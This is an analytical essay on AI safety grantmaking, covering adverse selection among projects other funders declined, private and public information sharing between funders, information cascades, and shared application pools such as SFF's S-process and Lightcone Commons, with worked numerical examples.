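| 2024 edition of a review of AI safety research | $9,000 | Open Philanthropy gave $5,000 but declined to fund a polished report for policymakers | The review came out in December 2024, but the report was never made |
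| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $37,000 | A regrantor thought philanthropists were afraid of work on China | Subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000 and the team grew to six |
| SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks | $100,000 | It could not take Open Philanthropy's money | Richardson worried that it was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders |

Of the three, the research review comes closest to being a declined project that was later funded. It attracted less attention than the 2023 edition, but Richardson would still have supported it knowing the outcome. Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors who paid for it, was less convinced that it had been a particularly good grant. The leftover money went towards the 2025 edition.

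ChinaTalk's growth suggests that regrantors can find good projects in areas other philanthropists avoid. But its audience figures do not measure its effect on AI policy, and nobody has named a funder that turned ChinaTalk down.

AI Safety Camp, a well-known project that helps people try out AI safety research in teams, struggled to find money. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) wrote that they were running the ninth camp without funds and would not run a tenth unless they found some. Five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, but the camp would lose that money unless it raised another $21,000. The camp survived, and the organisers were later raising money for an eleventh edition.

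AI Safety Camp's organisers measure its success partly by the grants its projects later receive. The camp lists two for its unfunded ninth edition, each worth $10,000, one from the LTFF. A policy project from the eighth camp had raised nearly $600,000, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. These grants show that other funders valued some of the camp's projects, but they don't show how much the projects achieved or what the participants would have done without the camp.

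Alexander's review of ACX Grants is a better guide to ordinary results, because it covers 73 grants instead of a few favourites. The grants totalled about $3 million and supported work in many fields besides AI safety. Alexander found that applicants with strong credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups, though Manifold was a notable exception. When Alexander liked an idea but doubted it would lead to anything lasting, the doubt was almost always correct.

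This counts against Chen's intuition that the best projects often look unpromising. It is only partial evidence, because Alexander reviewed only the projects he had chosen to fund, many grantees described their own results, and some sent no update. Alexander roughly estimated that the programme's start-ups had created $50 million in financial value, much of it from a single company. That fits Chen's claim that a few successes account for most of the value.

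In its 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund argued that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of its regranting programme. That is reasonable if the other grants only wasted money, since one very large success could repay the cost of them all, but it does not follow if some grants did harm. In Chen's severe-harm distribution, a funder could point to two great successes, twice as many as in the mild-harm distribution, and still have made the world worse.

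Manifund reports that its regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, so Richardson's six are about 3% of the projects. Richardson also thought that Timaeus, the most celebrated of the six, would probably have found other funding months later. A single success can show that a declined project is sometimes worth funding. To estimate how often such projects succeed or do harm, a funder would have to choose a set of them before knowing the results and follow every one.

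Early grants also influence later funders. Manifund believes that public comments by two of its regrantors helped Timaeus raise more money from SFF. A public endorsement could also help a harmful project raise more money, and the damage would then extend beyond what the original grant paid for.

It is hard to find public examples of projects that did serious harm after one funder declined them and another supported them. This is only mildly reassuring, because funders usually keep concerns about an applicant's character private, and a project that slightly speeds up dangerous AI research may leave no identifiable victim. Successful grantees, however, have good reason to publicise their achievements.

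## What funders tell each other about applicants

Linch Zhang reported in 2023 that some private donors had funded projects they assumed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) would back. They told one of the LTFF's managers that they had stepped in because they could pay sooner. The LTFF had already rejected several of these projects, and others seemed to the manager unlikely to meet its funding bar. Zhang did not say how many donors or grants were involved. Since the donors were relying on the LTFF's judgement, they had good reason to ask what it had decided.

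A funder can ask an applicant about an earlier rejection, or ask the funder that rejected them. Funders also forward applications to each other, and some have tried to set up ways for many funders to share information at once.

### Asking the applicant

The easiest method is to ask applicants on the application form whether other funders have rejected them. One commenter on Zhang's post thought applicants would usually answer honestly, because they had little to gain from hiding a rejection in such a small community. Zhang wanted funders to ask about a standard list of other funders, but thought it might be hard to decide who belonged on it. For example, a rejection by the US National Science Foundation means little to the LTFF, but one by Lightspeed Grants might matter.

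In its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which has since been replaced, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) required applicants to list funders that had declined to support the same or similar work and to guess at the reasons. An optional question covered earlier supporters that were giving the new work limited support or none. A funder that has worked with an organisation and then stops funding it probably knows more about it than one that has only read its application.

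Applicants may guess wrongly about why a funder rejected them. Luke Muehlhauser said that most guesses about Open Philanthropy's reasons for declining were wrong. Funders often don't explain their decisions. Zhang said that the LTFF did not usually give rejected applicants even the short explanations in the post. Zhang had once written fairly detailed feedback for an applicant but followed advice not to send it.

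Another commenter said that applicants who got feedback when a funder declined them could share those criticisms if a new funder asked where else they had applied. They could also say which criticisms they accepted.

### Forwarding applications

Funders have forwarded applications to each other for years. In a 2020 Q&A, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that the fund sometimes did so with the applicant's permission, but had no systematic programme for finding grantees further money. The fund also told applicants that it might ask to send their application to private donors or other large funders if it was uncomfortable making a grant privately.

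Most funders let applicants choose whether to have their applications shared with other funders. Open Philanthropy's team for building up the field of people working on catastrophic risks would share an application with another potential funder only if its form had asked for permission (*What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team*). Coefficient Giving offered the same choice in a call for work on AI governance, for which more than 20 other philanthropists wanted its recommendations. The form for the European AI & Society Fund's *AI Act Implementation Grants* (2024) had a yes-or-no question about sharing the application with partner funders.

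Some funders share more freely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) old form required applicants to let its advisers send their applications to any funder the advisers thought might be interested. SFF (2025) later agreed to share applications with the Effective Institutions Project, which expected to recommend $5 million to $15 million in grants to SFF applicants that year but would make its own decisions. In a call for proposals outside AI safety, Deena Mousa, a global health programme officer, told applicants that promising proposals might go to other funders unless the applicant objected.

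Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 1 July, allows the organisation to occasionally share personal information with funding partners and grantees. The policy covers the whole organisation and is broader than the promises on individual forms. It sets out what staff may do, so it is not evidence that they regularly tell other funders about declined applications.

When the LTFF closed in August 2026, it moved almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, where applicants had agreed to sharing. EA Funds said it might also pass promising applications, including some the LTFF had declined, to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), and promised to tell applicants whenever it did.

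A funder that forwards only some applications usually picks ones it likes, so a declined project it forwards is likely to be better than the average declined project. In the transfer to Lightcone Commons, though, the LTFF sent nearly everything it could. The next funder can't learn from either kind of forwarding which projects the first one thought were bad.

### Private checks between grantmakers

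Grantmakers mostly share negative information about applicants in private. In August 2023, Caleb Parikh of EA Funds wrote that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had compared notes "semi-systematically" for about a year. Parikh thought this was still hard to do for most applications because of data protection and the sensitivity of the information. Austin Chen said that Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on two of its roughly 20 grants, and that it had not asked more often mainly because it did not want to bother them.

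Zhang's post made Chen somewhat more inclined to check with other funders about applicants. Chen thought this was worth doing for large grants, such as those above $50,000, but could take too much of the grantmakers' time for smaller ones. Checking also makes applicants wait longer. A funder that works in rounds can send other funders one list of 40 names and ask for any red flags, while one that takes applications all year has to interrupt them each time it wants to check.

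If a funder asks several others, it has to wait for the slowest. If five grantmakers each have an independent 80% chance of replying within two days, the chance that all five will is about a third. Chen suggested setting a deadline, such as 48 hours, after which the grant would go ahead.

A $50,000 threshold would exempt most of Manifund's regrants, however risky the project. It would be better to decide whether to check based on how much damage the project could do.

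What the funder asks also matters. In the worked example, a project that the second funder approved was still worth supporting after an earlier decline, provided that good projects were worth ten times the funding bar and bad ones did no harm. Under those assumptions, hearing only that someone had declined the project would not change the second funder's decision, but hearing why could, as in Zhang's case of the project leader whose competence another grantmaker doubted.

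### The channel Zhang described

In the comments on Zhang's post, Scott Alexander asked why grantmakers shouldn't have a private Slack channel where one of them could name an applicant and invite the others to get in touch. Zhang replied, "we're working on something like this", though logistical and legal details remained. Zhang thought the channel could include the LTFF, Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff, Lightspeed, Manifund and perhaps a few European groups. It could not systematically include academic funders, governments or rich individuals, so it would not have helped the donors who guessed what the LTFF would do.

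None of these funders seems to have announced that the channel opened. Two weeks after Zhang's reply, Parikh described a narrower plan in the question-and-answer thread by Linch and colleagues. The LTFF was working out how to show Open Philanthropy more of the applications that the LTFF liked but could not afford to fund. Open Philanthropy could look at them but would not have to evaluate them. This plan would have helped good projects find money without warning anyone about bad ones.

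Asya Bergal's roles at both the LTFF and Open Philanthropy linked the two funders, although Parikh thought this had helped less than people might expect. In 2023 EA Funds announced that Bergal would step down as the LTFF's chair as part of a separation from Open Philanthropy, and that it was unlikely to let anyone hold both kinds of role again. It hoped to make funders' perspectives more diverse and people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The separation may have made shared mistakes less likely, but it also removed an easy way for the two funders to ask each other about an applicant.

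Funders could have a private channel that outsiders don't know about, but if so, it does not seem to reach everyone who helps decide on grants. In the 2026 post *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of SFF's evaluators complained that evaluators did not by default have the information that professional grantmakers had about various organisations. The evaluator added that they could not really coordinate with other funders, and suggested that SFF might not be "set up to deal with adverse selection". This fits Muehlhauser's remark that he knew specific things that counted against some of SFF's grantees. When EA Funds launched TAIF, it mentioned coordination with other funders as an advantage of seeing thousands of applications, but did not describe how TAIF would coordinate.

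Lightcone Commons has the closest public equivalent to Zhang's channel. Its evaluators can show their written assessments to everyone on the platform except applicants, or only to people they choose. If an organisation applies again in a later round, evaluators will be able to see earlier comments about it that their writers made widely visible. A criticism could therefore affect several decisions without the applicant seeing it.

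### What Zhang would share

Zhang gave several arguments against publishing why the LTFF rejects applicants. Its assessments could include private information, and writing them up would take time and might look like "punching down". Publication could also give subjective judgements too much authority and lead other funders to copy them. Sharing negative information would make applying riskier, which might deter some promising people.

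Most of the applicants that Dawn Drescher of AI Safety Impact Markets had spoken to wanted public criticism of their plans, because rejections from funders rarely came with feedback. But Drescher's platform was built around public feedback, so applicants who disliked the idea may have been less likely to talk to Drescher.

In reply to a commenter called Tiresias, Zhang listed what one funder should and should not tell another in private:

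| Share | Do not share |
|---|---|
| That the applicant has received a grant before, unless the funder promised to keep it anonymous | That the proposal fell below the funder's bar |
| Judgements of earlier work that the other funder cannot see | Poor results from an earlier grant if the work is public, especially if the other funder knows the field |
| Information about the applicant's character, with consent to pass it on | Anything the funder learned in confidence, such as a family tragedy that stopped a project |
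| The funder's own conclusion about the applicant's character, if there is no consent to pass on the information itself | |
| An expert's view of whether the work is new or good, if the other funder does not know the field | |

Tiresias wanted each funder to find its own experts. Zhang doubted that other funders would always have the time or skill to do so, and would not have been too surprised to learn of having missed key facts of this kind when making some past grants. In general, Zhang thought funders should be much more reluctant to share doubts about competence than doubts about character.

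Under these rules, a funder would not hear about the most common kind of decline, because proposals that fell below the bar are first on the list of things not to share. The rules would help funders avoid harmful applicants but would do little to warn a small funder that its pool was full of mediocre projects. The small funder can instead ask applicants about earlier declines and judge the proposals itself.

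### Information cascades

Funders also have a good reason to keep some verdicts private. Sharing them can start an information cascade, in which people copy earlier verdicts and stop adding their own evidence. EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* mentions both this danger and the unilateralist's curse in describing the organization's role in spotting harmful projects.

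The worked example shows how a cascade can start. As before, 20% of projects are good, and a funder's review is favourable for 70% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. Suppose a good project is worth twice the funding bar, so funders want at least a 50% chance that a project is good. Three funders review a project in turn, and only the first review is unfavourable.

| Funder | Its own review | Chance of being good if funders share only their decisions | Chance of being good if they share their reviews |
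|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unfavourable | 7.7%, so it declines | 7.7%, so it declines |
| Second | Favourable | 37%, so it declines | 37%, so it declines |
| Third | Favourable | 37%, so it declines | 80%, so it funds the project |

The second funder likes the project but declines it because the first funder did. It would also have declined after an unfavourable review, so the third funder can't learn from the decision what the second funder's review found. If the third funder understands this, it ignores the second decline, reaches the same 37% and declines too. Every later funder does the same. The first funder's review is unfavourable for 30% of good projects, and none of these will get money, however many funders review them.

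The third funder may not realise that the first influenced the second. If it treats the two declines as independent, it will put the chance at only 16%. The second funder could prevent this by saying that its own review was favourable.

Cascades take longer to start when good projects are worth more. If a good project is worth ten times the bar, the second and third funders will support any project they review favourably, even after earlier declines. Funders start to ignore their own reviews only after three declines.

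A funder that says "A scientist in a neighbouring field told us this is a common line of research" gives another funder evidence it can check, or lets it notice that it has spoken to the same scientist, whereas "We declined this" gives only a verdict. Zhang's rule about character lets a funder share its conclusion without the information behind it, so following the rule could start a cascade. The funder could at least say how many people it had spoken to and whether they had seen the problem themselves. The funder that asks can also write down its own assessment before asking. If that assessment is favourable, it can pass it on even if it decides to decline.

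### Fairness to applicants

A commenter called Yellow objected that Zhang's reasons for not publishing criticism also applied to sharing it privately. Yellow thought spreading subjective judgements privately could do even more damage, and that applicants would have more reason to fear it.

Yellow went through Zhang's cases and concluded that in most of them the funder should either make a public statement or drop the matter. Yellow thought funders should speak publicly about plagiarism and faked data, but should not pass on an acquaintance's low opinion of someone's research, which other funders should judge for themselves. Yellow also thought that a person who had failed to deliver on one small grant should be able to try again elsewhere. Yellow accepted private warnings in a few cases, such as repeated failures, and agreed that donors relying on the LTFF's judgement should ask what it had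 decided.

Yellow's approach is hard to apply to some concerns about character. Someone who has been mistreated at work may be willing to tell a funder but not the public. If that funder drops the matter, the next one may support the person responsible without knowing about the complaint. But private warnings are hard to correct. Drescher gave the example of a false rumour that an applicant is addicted to drugs, which a long-term flatmate could correct if it were public.

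Even when funders judge applicants fairly accurately, most of their warnings can be wrong, because serious character problems are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants have such a problem. Funders warn each other about 16 of them, and also about 49 (5%) of the other 980. Only about a quarter of the warnings are correct. If every funder acts on them, 49 people lose their chance of funding because of a mistake. If letting applicants reply cleared 33 of the 49 and none of the 16, half of the remaining warnings would be correct. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

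The commenter who had passed on feedback from earlier funders was uneasy about grantmakers telling each other things they would not tell the applicant. Zhang found the comment helpful and would have liked the LTFF to give more feedback if it had about three times as many grantmakers, but did not expect it to do so soon. Telling applicants everything could also reveal who had complained about them. A funder can sometimes avoid this by describing the concern in general terms and asking the applicant to respond.

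Chen suggested a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read. Chen said Manifund would be happy to share its thoughts with the applicant and everyone else 97% of the time. Unlike a private channel, this would also help individual donors, including any who want to know whether the LTFF rejected a project. But the remaining 3% probably includes many of the most serious warnings, so funders would still need to talk privately. Manifund has advised people whose grants are unsuitable for publication to go to other funders, such as the LTFF.

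Applicants may also have some legal rights to see what funders share. According to Coefficient Giving, people in places such as the European Union and the UK may be able to find out what personal information it has collected and disclosed about them, and to correct that information. Residents of Minnesota and Oregon can ask which third parties received their information. These rights have exceptions, but a grantmaker who writes to a colleague about an applicant should assume that the applicant may read the message.

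### Credit registries

Lenders in many countries share records of borrowers through credit registries and bureaus. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models banks that know the borrowers in their own area but not people who have just moved there. If the banks share their records, each can judge newcomers as well as it judges locals. Banks have more reason to share when borrowers move often and differ widely in quality, when the market is large, and when sharing is cheap. They have less reason if they fear sharing would help new competitors.

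By this reasoning, AI safety funders should be more willing than banks to share information about applicants. Their applicants vary a lot and can easily go from one funder to another. A new fund such as TAIF knows little about its applicants, like a bank in a town full of newcomers, and other funders lose no profits by helping it.

Credit records consist mainly of facts, such as how much someone borrowed and whether they paid on time. Funders could keep similar records of who received a grant, whether they finished the work and whether they sent a report. Other funders would have learned from such records about the LTFF grantee who produced no results and gave no explanation. They would learn much less about the quality of finished research or an applicant's character.

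Pagano and Jappelli found that lenders sharing information about borrowers can increase lending if adverse selection is so severe that safe borrowers have left the market. A factual record of past grants might likewise encourage reliable grantees to apply, because a funder that had never met them could see that they had delivered before. Private rumours are more likely to discourage people from applying.

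Credit registries also offer two protections that funders could adopt for applicants. Borrowers in many countries can see their own records and dispute mistakes. Italian banks can see only the past six months of a firm's rejections. A similar limit would be useful for grants, since projects can improve after being rejected. Lightcone Commons, for example, could limit how long evaluators see old comments.

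### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel

In 2026, SFF tried another form of consultation, asking organisations in the field as well as its own evaluators. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF, can refuse to arrange a grant, and is most likely to do so when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. It wanted outside advice on grants whose effects people disagreed about. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC invited organisations it trusted and had previously recommended for funding or worked with. They reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants, gave a positive or negative opinion or abstained, and could add comments.

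Nine organisations joined the panel. Four agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The panel has no veto and no formal role in SFF's S-process. SFC had earlier told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, a mistake for which the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. The panel's opinions can still contribute to a project losing its grant, because SFC used them when deciding which grants to refuse.

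Organisations in the same field may know things about an applicant that no funder does. They may also compete with the applicant for money, or disagree with its approach. SFC expects to consult them more often if AI causes more disruption, because it thinks more of the grants would then carry serious risks.

SFC shows the organisations' individual responses only to its own staff and the funders, so that the organisations can speak freely. It typically tells evaluators only how many opinions were positive and how many were negative. An evaluator who is told of six negative opinions cannot tell whether the organisations know of six separate problems or have all heard the same rumour. SFC could share the comments without names, but in such a small field evaluators might guess who wrote them.

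## Shared application pools and what they change

Checking with other funders takes time, and it works only if they answer. In a shared application pool, funders read the same applications in the same weeks, so none of them has to choose from the applications left after another funder has picked.

In the worked example, the second funder saw only projects the first had declined, so 37% of its grants went to good projects, compared with 64% of the first funder's. Suppose instead that both review all 1,000 projects and split the cost of any they both want. They share 98 good projects and 8 bad ones, and each pays alone for another 42 good and 72 bad. If every project costs the same, 54% of each funder's money goes to good projects.

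The two funders support the same 334 projects with or without pooling. Pooling spreads the harm from adverse selection evenly between them, but it doesn't improve their choices unless they learn from each other. A project that both want has a 92% chance of being good, compared with 37% for a project that only one wants. If only one funder wants a project, it should therefore ask the other why it doesn't.

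### The S-process

SFF's S-process is the main method AI safety funders use to share a pool. Each funder sets a budget and states how much it values each additional dollar to each project. That value usually falls as a project gets more money, so a funder may put the first $50,000 for one project at the top of its list and the next $50,000 below a different project. These values determine the order in which the funder would spend its money if it were the only funder. An algorithm then works through all the funders' lists together. When two funders want to pay for the same part of a project's budget, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

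Suppose Ruth has $200,000 to give and Tom has $100,000, and three projects have applied.

| Priority | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research team, up to $90,000 | Research team, up to $120,000 |
| Second | Training course, up to $100,000 | Newsletter, up to $80,000 |
| Third | Newsletter, up to $60,000 | Nothing |

Ruth has twice Tom's budget, so she pays $60,000 of the first $90,000 for the research team and he pays $30,000. Tom thinks the team could use another $30,000, which he pays alone. Only Ruth wants the course, so she covers all of it. They split the first $60,000 for the newsletter two to one again, and Tom adds the last $20,000.

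| Project | Ruth pays | Tom pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Training course | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Newsletter | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |

If Tom and Ruth had given without consulting each other, the research team would have received $190,000, far more than either of them thought it could use, and the newsletter only $10,000. If Tom had gone first, the course would have come to Ruth after he had declined it.

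Tom could try to save money by leaving the research team off his list. Ruth would then pay all of the team's first $90,000, and he could spend more on the newsletter. Lightcone Commons describes this temptation as a general problem in philanthropy, because a donor who waits for others to pay has more left for causes that only that donor cares about. In a shared pool, leaving the team off would also mislead people, since Ruth might take Tom's silence as a low opinion of the team. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that participants can game the system to some extent, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious.

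Most funders don't have time to read hundreds of applications, so the process also lets them rank evaluators. A funder might let one evaluator direct its first $100,000 and split control of the next $100,000 between two others.

Evaluators are short of time too. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF's process four times, reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications after SFF filtered out those without an initial endorsement. SFF asks evaluators for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if they only read. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. When an evaluator declines an application, the decision may therefore reflect only a quick look.

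### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, opens the S-process to more donors. According to Lightcone Commons, anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder if the organisers trust them with confidential information. Funders can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money.

Manifund counted 15 confirmed evaluators on the platform by 1 November. They include Mowshowitz, Habryka, Scott Alexander, Caleb Parikh, Lowe Lundin (the head of TAIF) and the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Richard Ngo. An earlier round by the same team had only about five, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*.

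Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off that the LTFF's managers announced in 2023, planned to give about $2 million each. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but by 1 November the forecast had risen to about $45 million. Lightcone Commons has since settled the grants and published a report on the round. One grant is $275,000 for Manifold, which Y Combinator once turned down.

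The pool started with LTFF applications whose applicants had agreed to sharing. Lightcone Commons also imported applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and sent those applicants instructions for editing them. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that have not applied. Some specialised funds now use the same pool. For example, anyone who applies to a fund sponsored by the non-profit Ought also enters the main round (Lightcone Commons, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*).

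Applicants give up some privacy in return. Under the rules in Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can read an application by default. Any of them may show it to outside referees or other third parties, and may say publicly that the person applied. Applicants with highly sensitive information can leave it out and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

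No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant. Habryka can refuse to process a payment through the platform's own non-profit or company, but the funder can still pay the grantee directly. The lack of a veto protects unusual projects that most evaluators dislike. It also leaves the unilateralist's curse in place, although other evaluators can object before the money goes out. The risk is also limited because an evaluator's support can lead to a grant only if a funder has chosen to rely on that evaluator.

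### A mostly public pool

The grantmaking.ai round in July 2026 used a more open approach. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) described a public database in which every AI safety project would have a profile. Applicants could add private details, such as how long their money would last and the status of their applications to other funders. If they kept these details up to date, a new funder could learn of an earlier rejection without asking anyone.

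Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, set out the rules for the first round, which offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and kept applications mostly public. The reviewers were Gavin Leech of the research group Arb, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and the Manifund regrantor Marcus Abramovitch. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away as regrantors.

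The round's 33 grants averaged about $30,000. Of the 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91 and 143 failed the screening, according to Manifund. If those groups don't overlap, the other 347 passed the screening but received no endorsement. A later funder should treat the three groups differently, since an endorsed project without a grant has passed a review and a screened-out one has failed a basic check.

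In April, Brooks promised that all reviews and decisions would be public. By the time the round opened in June, reviewers and funders could leave private comments, which a donor could ask to see. Brooks had also not decided how to handle negative comments, which could be a useful signal but could hurt people and projects if made public. Brooks considered having an AI system review comments, or showing criticism only to funders whose identity the team had verified.

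If only praise is public, donors can't tell whether a page has no comments because nobody read the application or because several people read it and disliked it. Showing how many reviewers read each application would help donors distinguish these cases without making any criticism public.

The reviewers could also see each other's scores, which can start an information cascade even though everyone gets the applications at the same time. Ethan Cole, a commenter on the announcement, suggested collecting reviewers' first opinions privately and then recording how they changed after discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for this round. Lightcone Commons also shows each evaluator's priorities to the others by default, and could address the same problem by hiding them until everyone has submitted a first version.

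### Rewards for early backers

An older proposal, the impact market, lets funders keep acting at different times but rewards those who choose well. Someone who backs a project early receives a claim to some of the credit for its results. If the project succeeds, a larger funder buys the claim. Dawn Drescher's platform, AI Safety Impact Markets, is named after this idea.

Suppose a project costs $20,000 and a later funder would pay $100,000 for the claim if it succeeded. Backing it is profitable on average if its chance of success is above 20%. In the worked example, declined projects as a group have a lower chance than that, but those that a second funder approves have a higher one, so a skilled backer could earn money by finding good projects among the declined ones. But a backer loses only $20,000 even if the project does great harm, so later buyers would have to refuse to reward bets that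 were reckless when made, even if they turned out well.

Lightcone Commons has a related incentive. It lets funders give budgets to direct grantors, who can support a project immediately instead of waiting for the round. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the round later allocates money to it, the first $10,000 of that money goes back to the grantor's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to refund part of a grant that nearly qualified in the round, and to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices turn out well.

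A grantor gets repaid for anticipating what the evaluators will like. Someone who backs an excellent project that the evaluators fail to appreciate may never get the money back, so the reward is weakest for backing the overlooked projects that impact markets are supposed to help. A longer record of results would reduce the problem if funders used it when setting budgets.

One advantage of direct grants over fast grants from an outside funder such as BlueDot is that the project can stay in the round, where the other evaluators still see it. When BlueDot fully funds a project, its applicants have no reason to enter the pool.

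SFF also makes Speculation Grants before its rounds, and these have the opposite effect on its pool. About 40 people can approve them from combined budgets of about $20 million. According to Manifund, more than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had already received one, so SFF's evaluators work mostly with projects that someone has already chosen to support. Lightcone Commons does not require an early grant, so projects that failed to get one from SFF can still apply there. Its pool could therefore be weaker than SFF's, but also less likely to exclude an unusual project.

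### Declines from outside the pool

A shared pool keeps its funders from inheriting applicants that other members turned down, but not those turned down by funders outside it. Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI) are not among the named funders of the first Lightcone Commons round. Manifund estimated that these five would together give about $1.65 billion to AI safety in 2026. The Commons round's forecast of $45 million is less than 3% of that.

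These funders mostly look for projects themselves. Projects they fully fund may never need the pool, while projects they examined and dropped can enter it with no record of that decision. Moskovitz's participation doesn't solve this, because he can fund a round without the other participants learning what Coefficient Giving's staff concluded.

Other rounds also overlap with the pool. SFF published its main recommendations on 30 September 2026, after applications to Lightcone Commons had closed but before Lightcone Commons' decisions were due. Tallinn and Moskovitz funded both rounds. A project that SFF had just declined could therefore go before the same two donors again within weeks.

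A pool can also lose its best applicants to faster funders such as BlueDot. The first Lightcone Commons round took about two months from its deadline to its recommendations. The Commons now aims for monthly rounds, and Habryka hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. That would give other funders less time to fund the best applicants first.

### Applications that come back

More frequent rounds could further lower the share of good projects in the pool, because fewer new projects would join the rejected ones between rounds. In the worked example, two funders leave 666 of the 1,000 projects unfunded, and only 18 of those are good. If all 666 stay in the pool and 1,000 new projects join them, the share of good projects falls from 20% to 13%. If the next round comes sooner and only 300 new projects join, the share falls to 8%.

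Imported applications have a similar effect. The grantmaking.ai team aimed to finish its decisions by 28 July, almost four weeks before the Lightcone Commons deadline, so the first Commons round could have included applicants it had turned down, even though the platform was new. Commons could label each application with the rounds it has been through and any major changes since. Evaluators could start with new applications or look for earlier ones that had improved.

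They would also need to know who had read an application. SFF requires its evaluators to skim every application in the round, but Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators ignore fields they don't know. Mowshowitz planned to leave out most projects outside a few areas of interest. A screening team reads everything, but a project in an unpopular field could still go through several rounds without any evaluator considering it seriously. Its failure to get money would be weak evidence about its quality.

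Some evaluators work for several funders. Lundin could turn down a project at Lightcone Commons and later turn it down again as head of TAIF. Abramovitch reviewed the grantmaking.ai round, has a Manifund regranting budget and leads the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 programme on Manifund. A third funder that counted two declines by the same person as independent would be too pessimistic about the project because, as with any shared adviser, both declines reflect one person's judgement. But an evaluator who has seen a project before may know why it was turned down and whether the applicant has fixed the problem.

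Overlapping roles can also create conflicts of interest. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026), an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, asked what the Commons could learn from the FTX-backed Future Fund. Young had heard at least one story of a regrantor giving money to people they found attractive, and reports of friends putting on a performance for regrantors. Young wanted evaluators to report conflicts more thoroughly, perhaps with prediction markets on whether each evaluator would fail to declare an important one.

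### Who has a reason to criticise

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn 2% of the money that funders allocate through them. An evaluator earns $20,000 for directing $1 million, but nothing directly for talking others out of a bad grant of the same size. That leaves goodwill and reputation as the reasons to give warnings, since good criticism may persuade funders to trust an evaluator with more money later. A funder that valued warnings could pay for them separately.

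Evaluators can record doubts about a person more safely if they limit who can read the assessment, but funders outside that group will not see the warning. Young wanted someone to build a system for reporting problems in the AI safety community but did not know how to keep it from having a chilling effect. In reply, Austin Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations and, ideally, publish its verdicts with reasons. Accused applicants could then answer the claims against them, but people who would speak only in confidence might still not come forward.

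### New donors from AI companies

People who have recently become rich through AI companies have the most to gain from a shared pool. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees will also have money to give, but most can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe roughly estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

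Much of this may go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if 1% of Ransohoff's figure went to AI safety projects, that would be $370 million a year, more than eight times the forecast for the first Commons round.

A software engineer with $500,000 to give may know AI well but not know which projects other funders have declined. Brooks notes that experienced grantmakers mostly share their opinions in private conversations that new funders never hear. This leaves the engineer in much the same position as the private donors who paid for projects on the mistaken assumption that the LTFF would back them.

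Not knowing that another funder rejected an applicant does more harm when a donor is inexperienced. A new donor can make up for much of this by relying on a good evaluator, even without knowing anyone at that funder, but still has to choose the evaluator well. Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates, or about 50 hours if they want to choose projects themselves.

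Mowshowitz worries that new donors will otherwise give to safe, well-known organisations, or to cautious intermediaries that are "worried about negative selection" and make correlated mistakes. On this view, small and unusual projects go unfunded partly because funders fear adverse selection too much. The worked example supports this view only for declined projects that pass a careful second review.

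A project's lack of funding is also a worse sign when funders have more money. In July 2026 Mckiev, a commenter on the grantmaking.ai announcement, thought there was more funding available than great applicants. If that is right, a project that is still unfunded has probably failed to persuade several funders who could have afforded it, and new donors should look harder for the reason.

That could reverse if AI companies lost much of their value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely a drastic fall, such as 80%, is within two years. One respondent cited the AI model Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could shrink old and new donors' budgets at the same time. Many good projects would then lose their funding for reasons unrelated to merit, as happened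 after FTX collapsed, and a donor who still had money would find a much better pool of applicants than usual.
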